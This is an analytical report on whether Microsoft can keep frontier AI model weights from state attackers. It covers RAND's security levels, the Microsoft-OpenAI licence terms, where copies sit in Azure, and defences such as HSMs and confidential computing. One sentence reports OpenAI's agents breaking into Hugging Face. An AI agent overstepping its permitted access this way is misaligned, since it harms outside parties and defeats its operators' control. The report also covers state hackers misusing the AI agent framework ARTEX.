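# Microsoft as a holder of frontier AI model weights, and what its security record implies

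## What are model weights, and what would it take to keep them from a state attacker?

Microsoft keeps some of the world's most capable AI models in its data centres. It trained some of them itself, and others belong to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose models Microsoft runs and sells through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft is a *hyperscaler*, one of the few companies, including Amazon and Google, that run very large public clouds. It is also a *custodian*, an organisation that stores or runs AI models whether or not it owns them. Hackers working for foreign governments broke into Microsoft in 2023, and the company responded with a large security reform. Whether it can keep a leading AI model from a determined state depends first on what an attacker would have to steal.

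A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and the finished numbers are the model's *weights*. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts everything a model learns in training as weights, and calls a model *frontier* if it matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

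Almost all the expense goes into producing the file. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. Prices have changed since 2024, but the file is worth stealing because using it costs so much less than producing it. A thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

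A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. When it runs a model on its own servers, it can see requests, refuse some of them, close abusers' accounts and withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this with a copy in someone else's data centre. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds it can remove them with further training. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted a milder version of this problem with deliberately published weights, which is that users who run a model locally are harder to monitor than users who reach it through a website. It also pointed out that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal take-down requests somewhat effective. Such requests would do little against a government that stole the weights and ran them in its own data centres.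 By 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Model weights are easier to protect than some of an AI developer's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) deals with the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. These are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can sometimes give them away in a short conversation. Weights are a single identifiable object, too large for anyone to memorize, so how well a company protects them is a fair test of its security.

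### Theft, stolen log-ins and distillation

"Stealing an AI model" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. An attacker who steals the weights gets a copy of the file, and the owner permanently loses control of that copy.

Misuse of a model through stolen credentials is a lesser loss than theft of its weights. The attacker uses a customer's password or access key to run the model through the owner's paid service, usually at the customer's expense, but does not obtain the weights. The owner's filters and logs still apply, though the attacker may find ways round them, and the owner can end the access by cancelling the credentials. RAND left the misuse of legitimate interfaces out of its study as a separate problem.

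Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a large number of questions, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe the main public example in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The requests went through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that strip out information about the user, and grey-market proxies known as transfer stations. Teams also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a developer blocked one path, software switched the traffic to another.

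The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 not until that August, so the list makes sense only if it includes later updates of the DeepSeek models.

Even if a state's companies can learn a great deal by querying a model, the state still has reason to steal the weights, partly because distillation captures only what the service will answer. If a developer withholds a dangerous ability from the public, or sells it only to selected customers, distillers lose much of their access to it, but the weights file still contains it. Defenses against distillation and theft also overlap little. Against distillation, the agencies recommend watching for odd patterns of use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between model developers and cloud platforms.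 None of these measures would stop someone who was copying the file from a server.

### RAND's five levels

Protection against that kind of theft is usually measured on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study already mentioned. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 routes by which an attacker might reach weights, from phishing to bribery to armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for a single operation, and estimated how feasible each route was for each class. Each security level on the scale is the protection needed to withstand the matching class of attacker. Microsoft refers to this scale in its own rules for frontier models.

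| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Two |
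| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state help such as intercepted communications | Four |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Eight |

The lower levels mostly require standard good practice, applied thoroughly. An organisation meets part of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider, and adds measures such as multi-factor log-in. At SL2, it keeps the weights encrypted and only on servers, in a limited number of places that it monitors. SL2 does not address insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks remaining at that level. SL3 addresses them by letting staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and by requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive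 actions.

At SL4, RAND advises a defender facing a state to stop trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points, because such attackers have large stocks of *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The benchmark calls for isolated storage, special hardware at every connection to the outside, a time delay for review, and *confidential computing*, which keeps data inaccessible to the machine's operator even while the chips are processing it. It also calls for vetting investors and occasionally testing employees' integrity.

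Another SL4 measure is a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the machine. It works because weights are much larger than the model's replies. If a model's file is two terabytes and everything leaving the machine has to pass through a channel of one megabyte a second, ordinary replies fit easily, but the whole file would need about 23 days of uninterrupted traffic, which gives the defender time to notice. The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful, with little burden on legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to the service.

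SL5 requires much more. The weights must stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Nobody gets unsupervised access. Software and hardware must come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable supplier, and the security should equal what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. Response times must be constant, so that an attacker learns nothing from measuring them. If a critical fault can be fixed only by plugging in an outside device, the service stays down.

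RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The hard part is serving customers, since a commercial model has to answer requests from the internet. RAND wanted new hardware that would let a model run without its weights ever leaving a sealed device. It suggested that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take "e.g., five years" to develop and deploy. Counted from 2024, that rough estimate points to about 2029, and only if the work began at once, which RAND doubted would happen without outside pressure. Some of the work has begun. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the level, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, and a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists.

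The scale is least reliable for state attackers. Its benchmarks are not meant as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed less at each higher level. About the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority.

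It also leaves open which level a "state attacker" calls for. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of state hacking groups, and RAND estimated that the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 of these a year. SL5 is for the few targets a government wants most. The weights of the world's best model would probably be among them, at least once the model had clear military or intelligence value, and in that case SL4 would not be enough.

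One of RAND's 38 attack routes, stealing an additional, less secure copy of the weights, is especially relevant to a cloud company. Otherwise comprehensive security fails if a second copy is less well protected. Nevo and colleagues estimate that a state group would have a more than 80% chance of succeeding by this route against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Hyperscalers are much better defended than that, but every custodian that runs a model holds a copy, and the owner's own precautions don't protect it. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

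### Where the laboratories stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, were at or just below SL3. Reuters' account of the story, published by Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributed the grade to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company had responded to its questions.

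Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to stop a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

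The reported grades rest on two anonymous people and one outside expert, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the broader claim, that the leading laboratories can't yet count on keeping their weights from a capable state, looks solid. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. The grades are for the two laboratories and don't settle how safe the copies held by cloud companies are.

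The laboratories stay at that level mostly for economic reasons. The Chinese-language World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports Rosen's further argument that cutting systems off from outside networks, policing a global supply chain and restricting employees' access would all slow model improvement, a real disadvantage for a company in a race. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, much as RAND expected that SL5 would need help from the national security community. The stakes rose in the same week, when the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to widely used encryption. Its joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread.

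### What state attackers were doing in late 2026

The clearest recent account of state hacking against cloud customers concerns ARTEX, a tool that someone using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their arsenal* (2026), its legitimate use is penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps largely on their own. In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused it, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group behind a long espionage campaign against telephone companies.

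The most detailed case involves Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) summarises Microsoft's post of 21 October 2026 on the case. The group used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 *tenants*, each of which is one organisation's separate area within a cloud identity system. In one run, between 10 and 14 October, it tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times, peaking at 2,900 failures a minute. Microsoft also blamed the group for compromising ConnectWise's cloud backup service.

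Most of the attempts failed, and Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the group got into. It said the activity did not stem from a compromise of its own systems or a flaw in them. When the group succeeded, it sometimes gained privileged access in an organisation's cloud less than three hours after first targeting it. Help Net Security reports a faster case, in which an AI agent started by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed secrets and five minutes later was taking data out of Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for customers' passwords and encryption keys.

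Microsoft stresses that none of the techniques is new, but a group can now make more attempts. RAND's feasibility estimates are for a single operation, and it warned that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each attempt has a one in twenty chance of working and fifty attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The true figure for one well-run target would be lower, because attempts on the same defences are never fully independent. Across thousands of tenants with different habits and mistakes, though, the calculation is a reasonable guide.

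TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using...* reports that attackers who "apparently" used ARTEX also stole data from three US intelligence agencies: the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The attackers are unidentified, so these breaches can't be attributed to a state, and it is unclear from the report how sensitive the stolen data was. TechRadar adds that ARTEX's developer has closed the project, but this has had little effect because thousands of copies were already online.

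By default, ARTEX also makes no attempt to hide, and its bursts of rapid requests stand out in a system's logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", and warned that later ones may be stealthier. A state that wanted a frontier model's weights would probably work more quietly than Storm-0940 did in October. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the publicly known campaigns probably understate what the strongest attackers can do.

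## Which frontier models does Microsoft hold, and on what terms?

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, its own MAI models, and Anthropic's Claude, though selling access to Claude doesn't by itself put Claude's weights on Microsoft's machines. The terms for each differ, and they affect who may open the weight files, for how long, and how many other companies have a copy.

Microsoft could have a licence to a model without storing its weights, in which case an intruder could not steal them from its network. It could also rent servers to a developer whose weights it has no right to use, and an intruder might still reach them. The companies publish much more about rights than about where copies are stored, so outsiders have to infer the locations, mostly from the services on sale.

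### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in about $13.8 billion by late 2025, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. An agreement of 28 October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake the two companies valued at about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

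The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Those rights included models built after *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to HotHardware, Microsoft could have lost access to the technology under the earlier terms once OpenAI declared AGI. The October terms kept a role for AGI but required an independent panel to confirm any declaration.

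Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, had a separate time limit. They would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI said research IP includes, for example, "models intended for internal deployment or research only", but excludes model architecture, model weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and intellectual property related to data centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all the excluded items.

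It is hard to tell from this whether the weights of an unreleased model count as research IP. The model itself does, but weights in general do not. The list of exclusions opens with the words "beyond that", so it most naturally covers only the other models, the ones OpenAI means to sell. On that reading, Microsoft had rights to the weights of commercial models through 2032 and to unreleased models until 2030 at the latest. On the other reading, it had rights to both through 2032. Either way, the October agreement gave Microsoft some right to models that OpenAI had not released and might never release. A state would be interested in those, since a model that a developer keeps in-house may be more capable than any it sells.

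Microsoft also kept rights to the weights, the architecture and the software that runs the model, which are nearly everything a thief would need. If it stores them close together, a thief could get a working model in a single intrusion, though having rights to all three doesn't show that Microsoft keeps them in one place.

Microsoft may do more with OpenAI's technology than sell access to it. Under the October terms, it could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it would face limits on computing power, which the companies set well above what leading models then took to train. So Microsoft's model developers, as well as the engineers who run the service, may have a legitimate reason to work with OpenAI's files. RAND's third security level is largely about limiting how many people have such access and how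 much access each has.

OpenAI and Microsoft loosened the arrangement on 27 April 2026 in another joint statement (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products go there first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI may now serve all its products from any cloud.

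The April announcement doesn't mention weights, research IP or unreleased models. It amends the earlier agreement, so the terms it leaves out presumably still stand. But the research rights were due to end when the panel confirmed AGI, and AGI seems to have been dropped from the deal. The April text makes OpenAI's revenue-share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, takes to mean that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft's right to the weights of the models it sells therefore looks secure until 2032, but its right to unreleased models is uncertain.

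### Where Microsoft runs them

Microsoft exercises these rights by selling OpenAI's newest models, mainly through Microsoft Foundry, an Azure service that offers models from several developers. Microsoft (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol became generally available there on 17 November 2026. Astra is the reasoning model for the hardest work, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber risk. Sol is cheaper and meant for software agents that run all day.

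Microsoft sells Astra through an option called Data Zone Standard, which promises that processing stays within the zone the customer picks. The zone can be the United States, the European Union or Asia-Pacific, and Microsoft lists a separate Astra price for each. Because a model can't answer a request without its weights in the memory of the machines doing the work, Microsoft must have Astra's weights in at least three parts of the world to keep that promise, under at least three sets of laws and local staff. Another option, Global Standard, offers the broadest capacity and is available across 28 Azure regions. That doesn't imply 28 copies of the weights, because a service of this kind can accept a request in one region and process it in another.

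Three is a minimum, because a busy model runs on many groups of machines at once and each group loads the whole model. RAND advises keeping weights in few places, which is hard for a service sold on local processing and high capacity. European customers have good legal reasons to want their data processed in Europe, so Microsoft isn't being careless. But any company that sells a frontier model worldwide ends up with its most valuable file in many buildings.

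Weights can also reach Azure through OpenAI's purchases of computing there. A developer that trains a model on rented machines stores its weights on them, including intermediate versions, at least until the work ends. OpenAI would control these copies as Microsoft's customer, but Microsoft would still run the buildings, machines and cloud software around them. If OpenAI uses part of its $250 billion in purchases for research, some unreleased models are on Azure regardless of the licence terms.

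### OpenAI's copies on other clouds

For a while, the contract kept many of OpenAI's copies of its models on Azure. Under the October 2025 terms, API products that OpenAI developed with other companies had to run there. (An API is an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.) OpenAI could use any cloud for products other than APIs and for API access by US national security customers. When OpenAI later announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing had changed. Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" OpenAI APIs, which keep no information between requests, and this included stateless calls that came out of the Amazon partnership.

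The April 2026 agreement ended this. HotHardware lists OpenAI deals with four cloud providers besides Azure: a $38 billion, multi-year computing agreement with Amazon Web Services, a reported $300 billion agreement with Oracle through the Stargate data centre programme, and deals with Google Cloud and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

The computing contracts don't show which models run on each cloud, so we can't tell from them exactly which clouds have a full copy of Astra. OpenAI could in principle keep its best weights off some of these clouds and use those clouds only for data preparation or smaller models. I doubt that it does this on all of them, because the Oracle arrangement alone is reportedly bigger than OpenAI's 2025 commitment to Azure, and a company is unlikely to buy that much capacity and never run a leading model on it.

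The worst-protected copy can account for most of the risk. Suppose that all five clouds hold the same weights and, to use invented figures, that four of them each have a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, while the fifth has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.9), or about 13.5%. If Microsoft is one of the four well-defended clouds, eliminating its risk entirely would reduce the total only to 12.7%. Bringing the weak cloud up to the standard of the others would reduce it to 4.9%.

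So even a perfect security record at Microsoft would not be enough to make OpenAI's weights safe, though a poor one could still make them unsafe, since nothing guarantees that Microsoft is among the four. Under the April agreement, the safety of OpenAI's models depends less on Microsoft's security than it did when Azure had exclusivity.

### Microsoft's own MAI models

Microsoft owns the MAI models outright and can decide alone where their weights go. It calls MAI-Thinking-1, which it announced in June 2026, its flagship reasoning model. HotHardware reports that Microsoft trained it from scratch on commercially licensed data, without distilling it from OpenAI's or anyone else's models. The November announcement, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), added a set of more specialised systems at Ignite, the company's annual conference. РБК-Україна's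 *Microsoft кидає виклик GPT і Claude*, a Ukrainian news report, lists all seven:

- MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash, for programming
- MAI Cyber 2 Flash, for finding and fixing security flaws
- MAI Image 2.7, for making and editing pictures
- MAI Realtime 1, for live spoken conversation
- Dragon Copilot Transcribe, for medical dictation
- Decision 1.1, which passes difficult requests to stronger models only when they need one

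It is doubtful that any of these is a frontier model, which RAND defines as one that matches the most capable models of its time. Before the November release, The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* reported that independent benchmarks put MAI well behind OpenAI and Anthropic and roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model. Microsoft AI claims that Code 2 reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5, at much lower prices. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* points out that these comparisons rest on selected benchmarks. It adds that a model specialised for everyday coding will do worse at advanced mathematics or science, and that Microsoft says it is still working on a general-purpose frontier model. For now, OpenAI's weights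 are almost certainly the most valuable model files on Microsoft's machines.

I would make a partial exception for MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft AI says that it beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a security benchmark, at less than 2% of the cost per task. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft has initially restricted the model to a small group of customers. One benchmark chosen by the seller is weak evidence of general hacking ability. But if the claim is even roughly right, the weights would be attractive to the groups that Microsoft tracks, because they would give those groups a capable tool that costs little to run and that no provider could switch off.

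Microsoft's flagship model would also be cheaper for a thief to run than its size suggests. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that the model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. It is a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only a small part of the network for each piece of text, here about 3.5%, so it needs much less computing power than its total size suggests. It is no easier to smuggle out than other large models, because at two bytes per parameter, a common way to store them, the file would take up about two terabytes. The Decoder quotes Microsoft as saying that its smaller MAI model works on older Nvidia chips such as the H100 and A100, which lowers the company's costs and would also lower a thief's.

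Some MAI weights are probably already outside Azure. HotHardware reported that the models Microsoft announced in June would also appear on OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten. OpenRouter mostly passes requests to other hosts, but Fireworks and Baseten run models for their customers, which normally requires a copy of the weights. For models offered this way, Microsoft has chosen to accept the same problem OpenAI has, that the weights are only as secure as the least secure copy.

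### Who gets the Licensed Weights?

At Ignite Microsoft also announced MAI Licensed Weights, which lets a business adapt an MAI model with its own data. According to Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, the customised model runs in the customer's own part of Azure and Microsoft doesn't publish the weights, despite the product's name. Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, reports that customers may run the models only in Azure, and РБК-Україна mentions a closed Azure environment.

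Microsoft is starting with a small number of companies. Microsoft AI's product page for the programme, *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, says the weights will first be available through its "Frontier Company" engagements and tells other customers to ask their account team. The early users include AT&T, Woven by Toyota, Alaska Airlines and Optimizely. AT&T tuned Code 2 Flash to analyse its 5G network and reports that the result beats GPT-6.1 Sol at a fiftieth of the cost. Woven by Toyota trained the same model on its past corrections to car software, and the tuned version produced fixes that were ready to merge in 44% of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework. Several of these customers are using the small Flash model, so the copies made so far may not include Microsoft's most capable weights.

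It is less clear whether a customer could copy the weights, and this question matters more for security than anything else in the programme. Microsoft could keep the weights inside a service that it runs. The customer would upload examples, Microsoft's software would adjust the weights, and the customer would get an address for sending questions to the model but no way to download it. Alternatively, Microsoft could put the weights in storage that the customer controls and rely on the licence to forbid taking them elsewhere. Both arrangements fit the description "runs only in Azure". Dobler's wording is about what customers are allowed to do, and a contract can forbid copying without making it technically impossible. Microsoft AI's product page doesn't specify which arrangement it uses.

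If customers can read the weights file, its safety depends on their security. An attacker who took over a customer's administrator account might copy the weights without entering Microsoft's internal systems. Storm-0940 sometimes gained that kind of access within three hours. A stolen copy could also harm the customer, because models can memorise parts of their training data and these are trained on confidential business records.

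If customers can't read the file, the programme adds little risk beyond the extra copies that Microsoft has to protect. I think this is somewhat more likely, but I'm guessing from Microsoft's incentives to charge for the models and keep customers on Azure. The Indian Express describes the approach as similar to open-weight models, with potentially greater security and control. That control depends on Microsoft holding the file, and would be close to nominal if a customer's administrator could download it.

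### Claude and other developers' models

Anthropic's models are in Foundry too. Microsoft's *Maia 200* mentions new tools that adapt "Claude in Microsoft Foundry" to healthcare and life sciences. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to buying computing capacity on Azure. The two arrangements are separate and have different consequences for custody.

A cloud company can sell another developer's model by running its own copy of the weights, or by handling log-in and billing and forwarding each request to the developer's servers. If Microsoft forwards requests for Claude, a break-in at Foundry might expose customers' questions and access keys. The thief could then use Claude at the customers' expense, but couldn't steal its weights, because Microsoft wouldn't have them. The catalogue listing looks the same to customers either way, so it doesn't show whose machines run Claude.

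The capacity commitment could put Claude's weights in Microsoft's data centres even if Foundry only forwards requests. When Anthropic trains or runs a model on Azure, a copy of the weights is on hardware that Microsoft operates, though Anthropic controls that copy as a tenant. The same is true for any other developer that rents Azure capacity for its own models, so Microsoft can hold a model's weights without a licence to the model.

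This inventory excludes open-weight models because anyone can download them, so nobody needs to steal them. Microsoft has signed an open letter supporting such models, according to The Decoder, and hosting them on Azure is good business for it. The October 2025 agreement also allows OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria.

### Who would answer for a theft?

The October 2025 and April 2026 announcements of the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI include no security standard for the weights, no duty to report a theft and no rule about who bears the loss. The October text comes closest, with a phrase about "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI. Both documents are short public summaries, and the contracts behind them may well be more specific.

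Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and is due revenue payments from it through 2030, up to a cap, so a theft that damaged OpenAI would also cost Microsoft money. Microsoft would bear only part of that damage, and the wider harm from a stolen model would fall mostly on people outside these contracts. If its MAI models were stolen, Microsoft would bear the whole commercial loss.

In the table, "access to the file" means the ability to read or copy a model's weights, which is much rarer than permission to send the model a question.

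| | OpenAI's models | MAI models run by Microsoft | MAI Licensed Weights | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights? | OpenAI; Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Microsoft | Microsoft owns the base model; rights in the tuned version depend on the licence | Anthropic |
| Whose machines hold them? | Microsoft's, and very probably those of other clouds | Microsoft's, and probably those of outside hosts for some models | Microsoft's, in the customer's part of Azure | Anthropic's suppliers, which include Microsoft if Anthropic runs Claude on its Azure capacity |
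| Who can grant access to the file? | OpenAI, and Microsoft for the copies it runs | Microsoft, and any outside host for its own copy | Microsoft, and perhaps the customer's administrators | Anthropic, and Microsoft if it runs a copy itself |
| Who answers for a theft? | The announced terms don't assign it | Microsoft, as owner | Depends on the licence | Depends on the contract |
| What remains unclear? | Rights to unreleased models since April 2026; the number of copies and which clouds have them | Which weights outside hosts received | Whether a customer can download the file | Whose machines serve Foundry's customers |

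## Where in a cloud can model weights be reached, and what protects them there?

After training and before a model first answers a customer, its weights pass through several systems, each with its own administrators, software and suppliers. Encryption protects the weights while they are stored or sent over a network. Protecting them while chips are computing with them is much harder, and the weights of a model that serves customers are in use nearly all the time.

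### Checkpoints in the training cluster

Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some chips fail along the way. To avoid starting again, the training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a complete copy of the current weights. A long run can leave many checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

Researchers need access to these files to compare checkpoints, fine-tune them and study how they work inside. RAND found that many existing research tools, including popular debugging software, give their users full access to the weights. An employee with such a tool, or an intruder using that employee's login, could copy the files.

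At SL3, RAND would let staff reach weights only through software that makes copying hard. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's answer. Certification needs care because even a function that returns a single weight could leak the whole model if someone ran it a trillion times. Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a machine that lets very little data out, or work without limits on computers that have no outside connection. RAND would allow 100 people to use the output-limited machines, 50 to use the isolated computers and 20 to make new copies. Some of its experts insisted on far fewer, in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction neither necessary nor feasible.

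OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how its staff request narrow access roles, GPT-4 suggests a suitable one, and people approve it where the rules require. For unreleased weights, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists further measures, including approval by several people for each grant of access, private network links and detection systems that OpenAI doesn't describe. Requiring several approvals is a good defence against one dishonest or careless employee, but a weaker one against an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore adds a delay, for example 24 hours, before a change to the code that handles weights takes effect, so that other people have time to block it.

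Training clusters now also run AI agents that execute code. OpenAI paused some of this work after the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, expanded its logs and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time instead of requesting when needed. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter standards cost a great deal and delayed its research. An agent inside the cluster already has access that an outside thief would have to gain, so developers have to treat anything it can reach as exposed.

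### Storage, permissions and keys

Checkpoints and finished models are encrypted at rest, which protects them if someone steals a disk. The encryption does almost nothing against a thief who gets in through the storage service, because the service decrypts files for any account with permission to read them.

The systems that grant permissions belong to the cloud's *control plane*, which also creates machines, attaches storage to them and sets network rules. An attacker with enough authority there may not need to break into the storage, because the control plane can let a new account or machine read it. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024), a research talk, lists control-plane exploits beside hackers and malicious administrators among the threats to cloud customers. Support engineers are another way in, because they sometimes need access to a broken system to repair it. RAND advises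 that nobody should hold such access permanently. Identity and network controls, on which the Secure Future Initiative reports progress, therefore matter more for a stored weight file than the strength of its encryption.

The decryption key also needs protection. A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and encrypts and decrypts data itself, so the keys never have to leave it. Cloud companies have usually run HSMs as a central service that many servers use over the network. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* (2026) announced that every new Azure server now contains one, the Azure Integrated HSM. Microsoft designed it to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for such devices, and to keep keys out of the server's memory even during use. Microsoft has also published the module's firmware and an outside audit, so customers don't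 have to rely entirely on its word.

A hardware security module (HSM) lets a server use a key without being able to copy it. An intruder who controls the server's software may be able to get the module to decrypt files for as long as the intrusion lasts, and the decrypted weights then sit in memory outside the module. The module still helps considerably, because the intruder loses access to the key once defenders remove them. A stolen key, by contrast, works until its owner notices and replaces it, as Microsoft learned when state attackers stole one of its signing keys in 2023.

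### Inside the accelerator

To answer a request, a server has to load decrypted weights into the memory of its *accelerators*, the GPUs or similar chips that do a model's arithmetic. On an ordinary cloud server, the cloud company's host software can read that memory. This software includes the operating system and the *hypervisor*, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Anyone who takes over the hypervisor, or the firmware beneath it, may be able to see everything running on top of it.

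Confidential computing is meant to shut the host out. Russinovich (2026), in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a set of slides by Azure's chief technology officer, and Microsoft's documentation describe roughly this sequence:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and leaves the key in an HSM, together with a policy that specifies which machines may receive it.
2. When a machine starts, its processor sets aside a *trusted execution environment*, an area of memory that the host cannot read, and computes a fingerprint of the software inside.
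3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip. This proof of what is running is called *attestation*.
4. A separate service checks the signature and issues a result.
5. Azure's key store compares the result with the owner's policy and Microsoft has it release the key only if the two match.
6. The software inside the protected area decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted link to a GPU running in a protected mode.

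Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the cloud operator still runs the physical machine, its firmware updates, the network and the storage, and the model's owner relies on it to keep the service available. But the operator never needs to see decrypted weights or the keys to them. Microsoft similarly promises that a model's provider can verify that whoever runs the service cannot extract the weights. If these protections work, an attacker with a stolen administrator account could shut a model down but not copy it. They would also resolve a tension in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which permits weights in a cloud but gives no third-party service access to them.

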